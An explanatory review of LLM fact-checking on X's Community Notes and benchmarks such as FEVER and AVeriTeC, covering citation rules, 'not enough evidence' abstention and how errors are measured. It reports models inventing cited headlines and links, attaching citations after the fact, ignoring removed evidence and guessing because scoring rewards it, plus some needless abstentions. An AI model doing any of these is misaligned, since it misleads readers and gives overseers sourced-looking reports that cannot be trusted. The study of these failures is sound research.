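# Cited evidence and abstention in LLM fact-checking

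## What does an LLM fact-checker do, and what is a confidently wrong correction?

An LLM fact-checker uses a large language model (LLM) to check a factual claim, usually by searching for evidence, and returns a verdict or a written correction. Researchers have tested these systems on collections of labelled claims for several years. Since September 2025, the systems have also written for the public on X (formerly Twitter). In X's Community Notes feature, contributors propose short, sourced notes on misleading posts and other contributors rate them. Outside programs can now propose notes too. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes X showed broadly in June 2026.

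A false correction gets the facts wrong, typically by telling readers that a true claim is false. It is confidently wrong when its wording shows no doubt. Three rules might make such corrections rarer: every correction must cite a source, the system may or must answer "not enough evidence" (NEE), and the text must stay short. But a rule that blocks wrong corrections will also block some right ones.

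### From a post to a correction

InFact, the system that won a 2024 competition in automated fact-checking, splits the work into six stages, each with its own prompt (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024, *INFACT*). The claim that half of some population group had received a vaccine by February 1 can illustrate these stages. The claim and the key piece of evidence come from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), but the steps in between are illustrative.

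Someone first has to choose the claim to check. Benchmarks come with claims already chosen. On X, a post enters the feed that AI writers draw from when users request a note on it or reply "@grok is this true?" The system must then judge whether the post makes a checkable claim. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and found that it sometimes treated jokes, satire and personal opinions as misleading claims. Better evidence would not prevent this form of over-correction.

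InFact first has the LLM interpret the claim by restating it using its author, date and web address, adding a country to "the group" and a year to "February 1", for example. People also make mistakes at this step. One claim in the competition's data was that the magazine *Scientific American* had warned that 5G was unsafe, but the human fact-checker checked whether 5G was safe instead of whether the magazine had issued the warning.

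The LLM next poses ten questions, such as what share of the group had received a vaccine by the end of January, and turns each into one or more search queries. InFact runs these against a fixed store of about 1,000 web documents per claim and retrieves the five documents closest in meaning to each query. The LLM then goes through the results one at a time, starting with the closest, and either answers the question from that document or outputs "NONE". InFact drops any question that the LLM can't answer from any of the documents. Suppose one document puts the share at 33% on January 31.

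To reach a verdict, the LLM summarises the answers, lists what is still missing and draws a conclusion, all in response to a single prompt. A rise from 33% to 50% in one day is unlikely, so the verdict is "refuted". The final stage produces a short justification. The equivalent on X would be the note itself, such as "Only 33% of the group had received a vaccine by January 31, so the 50% figure is false", followed by a link.

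Suppose the 33% counts people with two doses, while the post counted everyone with at least one. The post is then right and the correction is wrong, yet the correction expresses no doubt, its link works, and the number appears on the linked page. The system made the mistake when it selected the passage, and every later stage relied on that passage.

### The verdict labels in FEVER and AVeriTeC

Measuring such errors requires claims with known labels, and two datasets have become standard for this. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators compared each of the 185,445 claims with the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages and labeled it Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also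 recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim, and a system earns credit for those labels only if it returns the right sentences with the correct label.

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Besides Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Evidence, it has a fourth label, Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking, for claims on which sources legitimately disagree and for technically true claims that mislead by leaving out context. Annotators rewrote each fact-check as questions and answers with web sources, and another annotator gave a verdict from those alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and claims that still produced disagreement were removed. The dataset also excludes predictions, opinions and claims that depend on images or video, so it hardly tests the first step, choosing what to check.

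The two datasets apply NEE differently. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was a Wikipedia sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to rely on their own knowledge of the world. Schlichtkrull and colleagues accept common-sense steps beyond the evidence, as in their vaccination example. Under the FEVER guideline, the same vaccination claim with the same document would probably be NotEnoughInfo. How often a good system should abstain, or decline to give a decided verdict, therefore depends partly on convention. Annotators who follow the same convention also disagree sometimes. When a second set of annotators redid 100 AVeriTeC claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

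### What plain accuracy hides

The table compares the true label of each of the 500 development claims in AVeriTeC with InFact's output. The first number in each cell is for InFact using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the second is for InFact using Meta's Llama 3. Both models date from 2024.

| True label | Output: Supported | Output: Refuted | Output: Conflicting | Output: NEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (122 claims) | Correct: 91 / 83 | False correction: 19 / 16 | False correction: 5 / 0 | Unneeded abstention: 7 / 23 |
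| Refuted (305) | Missed falsehood: 24 / 27 | Correct: 253 / 206 | Correction, but too mild: 13 / 1 | Unneeded abstention: 15 / 71 |
| Conflicting (38) | Missed misleading claim: 9 / 13 | Correction, but too strong: 19 / 19 | Correct: 10 / 0 | Unneeded abstention: 0 / 6 |
| NEE (35) | Unsupported approval: 9 / 8 | Unsupported correction: 16 / 7 | Unsupported correction: 2 / 0 | Correct abstention: 8 / 20 |

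When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, as in the bottom row, a correction may still turn out to be true, so "unsupported" is a safer word for it than "false". An NEE rule is still meant to prevent such corrections. Abstaining unnecessarily on a refuted claim also does harm because it leaves the falsehood uncorrected, but at least the fact-checker hasn't endorsed it.

Accuracy is the share of claims in the four "correct" cells. It was 72.4% with GPT-4o and 61.8% with Llama 3. The GPT-4o version settled many more claims correctly because it answered more often, not because it was wrong less often when it answered. It returned NEE 30 times, compared with 120 for the Llama 3 version, so coverage, the share of claims with a decided verdict, was 94% rather than 76%. About the same share of decided verdicts were right, 75% with GPT-4o and 76% with Llama 3, but there were 24 false corrections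 of supported claims with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama 3. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it counts calling a true claim false the same as an unneeded NEE. Rothermel and colleagues regard a refuted claim that comes out as NEE as a less critical error than a confusion of Supported with Refuted.

The mix of labels distorts accuracy further. Journalists mostly pick false or misleading claims to check, so 61% of the development claims are labelled Refuted. A program that always answered Refuted would score 61%, and InFact with Llama 3 got just four more of the 500 claims right. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies from 41.5% to 75.2% for various systems on this set, so some do worse than always answering Refuted. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, also warns that accuracy and related scores can mislead on datasets with unbalanced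 labels. FEVER's test set avoids the problem because it has equal numbers of each label. In AVeriTeC's test set, only 6.2% of claims are NEE, so a system that never abstained would lose very little accuracy.

The labels contain errors. Rothermel and colleagues examined 20 claims that InFact had apparently got wrong. For more than half of them, the official label was debatable or InFact's answer was a valid alternative, and only six were clearly InFact's errors. One claim labelled Supported places the politician Nate McMurray in Grand Island, Nebraska, but he served in Grand Island, New York. Twenty cases are too few to justify adjusting the table, but some of its "false corrections" may well be right. InFact's six clear errors included confusion between claims that the evidence refutes and claims that it merely fails to support, a distinction that NEE depends on.

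### Faithful is not the same as true

A correction that cites sources can fail in two separate ways. It can be unfaithful, meaning that it says something those sources don't support, or it can be false.

Suppose a correction says a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a newspaper article with that date, but the date is a misprint and the bridge opened in 1923. The correction is false even though it is faithful to its source. Another correction says that Shakira is not Canadian and cites the sentence about a Colombian singer. This correction may be true, but it is unfaithful because the cited sentence does not establish it.

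FEVER's labels describe support in this sense. Supported means that Wikipedia supports the claim, and *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition on the dataset, begins by noting that information sources can contain errors. A high FEVER score is therefore evidence that a system reads its sources well, but weaker evidence that it picks good ones. Faithfulness is still worth checking separately from truth, because a reader or a program can check it with only the note and the linked page, whereas checking truth may require a new investigation.

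### The three rules

X's requirements for AI notes include two of the rules explicitly and the third implicitly. According to X's developer guide, a note needs 1 to 280 characters of text, including a source URL, and a classification of the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading.

The first rule, a mandatory source, has a weak version that requires only a link and a strong version that requires the linked page to support the correction. For new AI writers, X automatically checks that at least 95% of a writer's 50 most recent notes have links that load, but a page that loads may still be irrelevant to the claim.

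The NEE rule can be an option or a default. As an option, NEE is one of the verdicts the model may choose. As a default, NEE is the answer unless the evidence passes some test. A validation rule can enforce this default after the model answers by replacing its verdict with NEE if the required support is missing. X's form has no NEE value, so an AI writer that lacks evidence abstains by submitting nothing, as the one Miller and colleagues describe may do. The reader then sees a post without a note and cannot tell whether the writer found the post accurate, found no evidence either way, or never looked at it.

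The length limit is the easiest rule to enforce, but its effect is the hardest to predict. A short text contains fewer statements that could be wrong. It also leaves less room for qualifications, such as "two doses", which would have exposed the error in the vaccination example.

A note that meets these requirements is still only a proposal, and ratings decide whether the public sees it. Contributors mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the feature's earlier name, describes how a program turns these ratings into a score. The program models each rating as the sum of the general tendency to rate notes helpful, the rater's leniency, the note's own score, and the product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's viewpoint. It estimates all of these from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. The note's own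 score rises when raters who usually disagree both find the note helpful. If only one camp likes it, the viewpoint product accounts for the ratings and the score stays low. In the 2022 version, a note became "helpful" at a score of 0.40 and "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and anything in between needed more ratings. The designers preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones. By 2026, a note needed about ten ratings in practice to become "helpful", according to Miller and colleagues. The score measures agreement among raters, which is a reasonable sign of quality but not a check of the facts.

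### Why the share of false posts matters

The share of published corrections that are wrong depends on how many of the posts are false, as well as on the checker's accuracy. For example, if 200 of 1,000 posts are false, and a checker corrects 90% of the false posts and mistakenly corrects 5% of the true ones, it makes 180 right corrections and 40 wrong ones. About 18% of its 220 corrections are then wrong.

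A more cautious checker corrects 80% of the false posts and 2.5% of the true ones. It publishes 160 right corrections and 20 wrong ones, so 11% of its 180 corrections are wrong, a smaller share than the other checker's. But it also leaves 20 more false posts uncorrected. If leaving a true post alone counts as a correct decision, both checkers handle 940 of the 1,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 94%. The choice between them depends on how much worse a false correction is than a missing one.

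In general, if a share *p* of posts is false and the checker corrects a share *a* of the false posts and a share *b* of the true ones, the wrong share of its corrections is

(1 − *p*) × *b* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

On a mix like AVeriTeC's test set, where 62% of claims are refuted, only about 3% of the first checker's corrections are wrong if all the other claims are treated as true. On a stream where 5% of posts are false, slightly more than half of the same checker's corrections are wrong. A benchmark of claims selected by journalists can therefore make a system look much safer than it would be on ordinary posts. X's feeds fall somewhere in between because they consist of posts that users have already questioned. The smaller feeds require more user requests and contain a higher proportion of posts that end up with a Helpful note.

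## Does having to cite sources make the verdict more accurate?

A rule that every correction must carry a link leaves open where the link comes from. Suppose someone posts in August 2026 that Enrique Lores is PayPal's chief executive. The post is true, since Lores took the job on March 1, but a model whose training data ends earlier may remember Alex Chriss in the role. (The example adapts a test case from Walters, Chen and Toni's *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026).)

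The model could link from memory, writing that Chriss runs PayPal and adding a plausible paypal.com address that may never have existed. It could also settle on Chriss first and then search for a page that supports that answer. If it finds an old press release, the link works and the page supports the correction, but the correction is still false. Or it could look up who runs PayPal and decide only after it has seen the results. It would then probably find Lores, although it could still misread a page or rely on an outdated one.

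A model can cite a link from memory, answer first and then look for a source, or read sources before answering. All three would satisfy a rule that asks only for a link. But a source can make a verdict more accurate only if it can change or block the verdict, and a link cited from memory cannot do either. Looking for a source after answering helps only if the model withdraws an answer when it finds no support, as the validation rules in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) require. The source can shape the answer from the start only if the model reads it first.

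### Links from memory

In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), three models without search invented most of the news headlines they cited. The researchers told the models whether each of 12 political statements was true and asked them to prove or disprove it with headlines from ten named news outlets. They then looked up each headline in a news index. None of the top ten results resembled the headline in 3,990 of 4,096 cases for GPT-4o-mini, 1,795 of 1,805 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 322 of 344 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which usually left out the source or headline. The index may have missed some real articles, but probably not enough to explain these results. Because the models had been given the correct verdicts, asking for sources could only add errors.

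LLMs do somewhat better with academic references. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for references to 100 computer science papers. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 described real papers but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that don't exist, although the prompt allowed the model to leave fields blank. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced references almost word for word. Accuracy on well-known papers is of little use to a fact-checker on X, who mostly needs recent and obscure pages.

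Letting models search the web reduces the number of links they invent but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten search-enabled models and research agents gave in answer to research questions. They counted a link as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, the share of invented links ranged from 3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 13% (Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode), though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved. In a second test with somewhat newer models, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to load, as did 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking for more sources didn't help, and the deep research mode that invented the largest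 share of its links also gave the most, 113 per question.

Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the newer models a tool that tests links, the share of links that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. X also checks automatically that links load. But neither check necessarily changes the verdict. In the PayPal example, the model could replace its dead link with a live page about Chriss, and the correction would still be false, even though it would look better.

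### Answering first

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given retrieved documents along with the question. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the document to produce the statement. "Reliance" is a clearer name for this extra condition, because "faithful" usually means just that the source supports the text. One way to test reliance is to alter the relevant passage and see whether the answer changes. Walters and colleagues cite an experiment of this sort in which one open model had added as many as 57% of its citations after the fact.

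Giving a model the verdict in advance can improve its citations without much improving its reasoning. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a system that writes fact-checking articles from supplied evidence was also given the original fact-checkers' verdict. Its citation precision, roughly the share of its citations that are right, rose from 0.051 to 0.210. Its citation recall, the share of the needed citations that it gives, rose from 0.138 to 0.304. But the match between its reasoning and the professionals' barely changed, from 0.298 to 0.311. The verdict was right in this test, but a model that starts from a wrong verdict may also find citations more easily, so good-looking citations are weak evidence that the model got its answer from them.

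### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

A system can appear to read first and still answer from memory. Even if the evidence is in its prompt, the model may reach the verdict it would have given anyway and cite whichever sentence fits. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, devised a test for this, Fact-Ablated Evaluation. It works as follows:

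1. Give the model a claim and a numbered list of sentences. Ask for a verdict (supported, refuted or NEE) and the sentences that justify it.
2. Delete the sentences that the model cited.
3. Ask for a new verdict on the same claim from the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat until there have been four rounds of deletion.

A model checking the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London might cite a sentence that says so. If that sentence is then removed, the model should answer NEE (not enough evidence). Llama 3 8B instead tended to keep its verdict and cite an unrelated sentence or none at all.

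All the claims in the test are ones that the full evidence supports or refutes. Let *a*₀ be the model's accuracy with all the sentences and *a*ᵣ its accuracy after *r* rounds of deletion, always scored against the original label. Deng and colleagues define three measures:

- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀
- End-State Retention = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀
- Ideal Offset = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4

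Each score equals 1 if the model never gives the original verdict once its evidence is removed. The second name is confusing because a high score means the model retains little. The table reverses the first two scores to show how much accuracy remains on claims from FEVER. Low numbers in the last two columns are good.

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | Share of accuracy left after one deletion | Share left after four |
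|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence, but their results support a weaker claim. A document often states a fact twice, so a model may reasonably keep its verdict after one deletion. The last column is therefore the better guide to memory. In that column, GPT-4o-mini and Llama kept a substantial share of their accuracy on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia. On the study's three other datasets, which cover science, climate and COVID-19, GPT-4o-mini kept less than 4% of its accuracy.

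The fine-tuned model is more worrying because it was the most accurate, yet its verdicts hardly depended on the sentences it cited. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only claims paired with their evidence, so the model never learns to abstain when the evidence is missing. Deng and colleagues' alternative adds a second copy of each training example with the evidence removed and NEE as the right answer. This made the verdicts depend almost completely on the evidence. Accuracy fell by half a point on FEVER but by nearly ten points on the climate claims, from 84.5% to 74.9%.

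The models in this test are from 2024 and 2025. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a stricter test that avoids the problem of repeated facts by replacing all the evidence with passages written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave decided verdicts on 43 of 300 claims, 33 of which matched the verdicts it gave with the proper evidence. A 27-billion-parameter model gave 21 decided verdicts, 17 of which matched. Sixteen of the smaller model's 43 verdicts and 4 of the larger model's 21 disagreed with the claim's label.

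A model that relies on memory can still be correct, and Fact-Ablated Evaluation counts only verdicts that remain correct. It shows that a citation may play no part in a verdict. Testing whether reading sources prevents errors requires comparing the same models with and without sources.

### Checking claims with and without search

Some recent models call far too many true claims false when they have no evidence and cannot abstain. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68–70% of true claims false when they had to answer "True" or "False" from the post alone. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true claims and on false ones, was 0.62 and 0.63, which implies that they caught over 90% of the false claims. If half the posts were true, more than 40% of the posts such a model called false would actually be true. Gemini 3.8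 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.79.

Search can let a model assess more claims but also lead it to get more of them wrong. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 697 claims, extracted by hand from 47 news reports that GPT-4o had written from prompts containing planted errors. GPT-4o judged each claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five Google results, mainly titles and short snippets. Search cut the share of claims the model couldn't assess from 45% to 16%, but raised the share it got wrong from 4.7% to 13%.

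| GPT-4o's answer | 165 true claims, no search | 165 true claims, search | 532 false claims, no search | 532 false claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 143 | 112 | 29 | 68 |
| False | 4 | 24 | 206 | 381 |
| No assessment | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

With search, GPT-4o would have issued 405 corrections instead of 210. That is 175 more right corrections and 20 more wrong ones, which raises the share of wrong corrections from 2% to 6%. These shares are low because three quarters of the claims were false. If half had been false, search would have raised the share from about 6% to 17%. GPT-4o also did worse on true claims with search, confirming 31 fewer of them.

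Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong assessments to irrelevant search results and 27 to bad reasoning. In the other ten, the search had returned nothing. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which it had no search results. The researchers suspect that the empty list in the prompt led it to guess "false", which was usually right only because most of these claims were false.

Newer models gain much more from search, at least when what they learned in training is out of date. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and six configurations of downloadable, open-weight models. For some questions, the models had to judge whether a claim was accurate. These claims used either the current or the outdated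 value, so a model couldn't do well by rejecting everything. Access to search raised accuracy on these questions by 27 to 42 percentage points.

The two results are compatible. Walters and colleagues chose facts that a model was bound to fail on from memory, and made sure it could reach a page with the right answer. Yao and colleagues used many claims about invented or local events, for which there may be no such page. They also used an older model, GPT-4o, which received only what the search engine displayed.

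Luna, a current model, opened no page in 54% of cases when it used OpenAI's search. Asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site. If a post had correctly named Lores as chief executive, the same mistake would have led Luna to mark the post as wrong. Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened.

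Models may skip reading on questions that are harder for other reasons, so this comparison doesn't prove that opening the page helps. Walters and colleagues tested this more directly by putting the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt for 50 outdated sports claims. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the 50 claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when it was given the page. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The small Qwen3 8B improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Its failures show that a model can take in the right information and still give the remembered answer. In these cases, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the model's internal processing, but the old club overtook it in the final layers.

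Most prompts in the study required a fixed answer line with a "cannot verify" option. In a separate check, this line reduced Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points, so answers in ordinary prose are probably worse.

A model can open the right page and still misread it. The company Vectara tests how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites its results for October 22, 2026, when the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Models seem especially likely to misread a page that doesn't mention the point at issue. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which used deliberately difficult legal claims, models wrongly judged that a court decision supported 4.3% of the claims it contradicted and 15.4% of the claims it didn't address. Such errors are common enough to matter when a correction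 must rely on one linked page.

### Curated evidence that contains the verdict

Better sources should help if irrelevant search results are the problem. The largest reported gain comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 political claims on its six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Each model answered from memory or with its own web search, and again with summaries of PolitiFact articles in the prompt.

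DeVerna and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, precision *P* is the share of the model's uses of it that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of claims with that rating that the model labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is the unweighted average of the six ratings' F1 scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

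The macro F1 of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the prompt included six summaries. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, an account of the study for general readers, presents this as the best setup, but the paper itself reports a slightly higher score, 0.92, for GPT-4o with web search and the summaries.

But the summaries contained the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote each one from a PolitiFact article and its rating, and put the rating in brackets at the end. The database included the article on the claim being tested, and the search ranked its summary in the top six for 98% of claims, so the model only had to recognise the matching summary and copy the rating. The models seem to have done this, since GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini, o1 and both DeepSeek models scored 0.23 to 0.38 without summaries and 0.89 to 0.91 with six. Most of the gain probably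 comes from the rating, but because every summary included it, the experiment can't show how much the evidence would have helped by itself.

Ordinary web search has the same leak. GPT-4o scored 0.26 from memory. Its search version scored 0.76 without any summaries, but 46% of that version's replies linked to the exact PolitiFact article. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which almost never gave a link, fell from 0.32 to 0.27 when it could search.

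DeVerna and colleagues argue that lack of access to the right information, not weak reasoning, holds models back. Their experiment shows this only when that information is a finished fact-check. The result is still useful because old falsehoods keep returning, and a system that recognises them can reuse a professional's work. But a new rumour has no fact-check to find, as the researchers acknowledge when they discuss breaking news.

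The scores are also a weaker measure of false corrections than they seem. Rating a "Pants on Fire" claim merely "False" counts as an error, although a reader would get the right message. Even the best setup gave the correct rating to only 64% of "Pants on Fire" claims. A macro F1 of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the corrections would be false.

### When sources disagree

When a claim has no finished fact-check, a search may return pages that contradict each other, and a model that reads them must still judge which is more reliable. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency carried the story, while the BBC reported that Pogba called it fake.

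Ge and colleagues turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. They kept the 611 claims for which GPT-4 found pages supporting each answer. Three open models then answered the questions from the most relevant paragraphs. When each paragraph got one vote, the models were about 80% accurate, no better than always answering "no", which was right for 486 of the 611 questions. The macro F1 for voting was about 46 out of 100, close to the 44 for always answering "no".

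Asking the models to reason first or to look out for misleading passages brought the best macro F1 to between 68 and 72, depending on the model. Ge and colleagues then added descriptions of each source's record, taken mainly from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. These added only about 1 to 2.5 points to the score of the best prompt without them. The descriptions worked best when the model received them alongside the paragraphs as it wrote its answer. Ranking paragraphs partly by the credibility of their source tended to make results worse, because the most credible source often isn't the one that addresses the claim.

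Merely naming a source can also mislead a model. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, gave models false statements with and without an invented attribution, such as "Experts at The Lancet claim that…". When the statements were attributed to a randomly chosen source, GPT-4o-mini's rate of false responses rose from 24% to 64%. These rates are rough because the responses were graded by another model, which was right only about 75% of the time on a separate benchmark, but the increase is large. False posts often name a source, and a fact-checker that defers to it will miss the falsehood.

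### Which citation rule prevents false corrections?

Only reading sources before giving a verdict has experimental support, and the benefit depends on the quality of the sources. The strongest evidence is a gain of 27 to 42 points with 2026 models, on facts for which a good page was available. However, false corrections rose from 4 to 24 when GPT-4o worked from snippets that were often irrelevant, which is evidence against relying on search alone. Adding links from memory or finding them after the verdict mainly makes errors look sourced, and no comparable evidence shows that either practice makes verdicts more accurate.

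A rule can require a system to open the page it cites and require that the page support the correction, though it can't easily control the order in which a model thinks. Data from Walters and colleagues suggest that requiring the page to support the correction would catch many errors. When models had to give a source for each answer, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. A perfect check of each answer against its own source would therefore have stopped about four fifths of the outdated answers and fewer than 1% of the current ones. However, the models were answering open questions, not correcting posts, and a real check would make mistakes.

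## Do models use a "not enough evidence" option when the evidence is missing?

When a check finds that a page doesn't support a correction, the obvious alternative is for the system to answer "not enough evidence" (NEE). This option prevents false corrections only if models choose it when the evidence doesn't settle a claim, and it does harm if they choose it when the evidence is good enough. Studies have found both underuse and overuse of NEE, sometimes in the same model.

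### Why models guess

Most tests of language models reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question about someone's birthday. A model that guesses a date at random will be right about once in 365 tries, so over many such questions it will earn a few points, while a model that answers "I don't know" will earn none. In the paper behind this example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however unlikely a guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong scoring.

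They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point. At 75% it costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and at 90% it costs 9.

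Penalties like these can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

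Fact-checking benchmarks are a partial exception because "not enough evidence" (NEE) is one of their verdicts, and a model earns credit for choosing it on claims with that label. But AVeriTeC has so few NEE claims and so many refuted ones that a model guessing blindly would score better by answering "refuted" than by answering NEE. If the claim is true, answering "refuted" is a false correction.

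Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that the resulting model would make errors even if the text contained none. Its error rate would be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of all birthdays wrong. These bounds apply before the later training stages, which reduce such errors. They suggest that a model working from memory is most likely to invent the obscure dates and figures that a correction often depends on.

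The scoring argument shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing this incentive explains. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. In one version, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models then made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, so a developer who selected for accuracy would reject this version. Two studies that changed how models were trained give more direct evidence that training matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance,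 particularly in larger models. After Deng and colleagues trained their Llama model on claims with the evidence removed, it almost stopped giving unsupported verdicts.

### Related evidence that doesn't settle the claim

Models can abstain when they plainly have no evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 questions. Instructing the models to abstain was enough to stop unsupported answers, but both also declined 10% of the answerable questions. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to check claims about 195 short videos. When they withheld all web results, leaving only descriptions and transcripts of the videos, one version of their system answered "insufficient" for 153 claims.

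Claude did much worse when it had web results that were related to the claim but didn't settle it. Human annotators had judged the evidence insufficient for 59 of the 195 claims. Claude recognised 15 of these when given all the evidence, and only three when it chose its own evidence and gave a verdict in a single pass. More evidence also made it more willing to decide. It recognised 31 of the 59 with the three most relevant pieces of evidence, but 14 with seven.

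Chen and colleagues therefore moved part of the decision to abstain from the model to a program. The program adds one piece of evidence at a time, up to ten, and prompts the model after each to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If the model never answers yes with at least 80% confidence, the program outputs "insufficient". Compared with the same search without forced abstention, this raised the number of insufficient cases recognised from 12 to 23 and the number of needless abstentions from 24 to 38. Some of those needless abstentions may have been reasonable, because the model received only the first 150 characters of each piece of evidence. The newer GPT-5.5 also got better at recognising insufficient cases with this program, whereas the open model Qwen 2.5 72B hardly improved.

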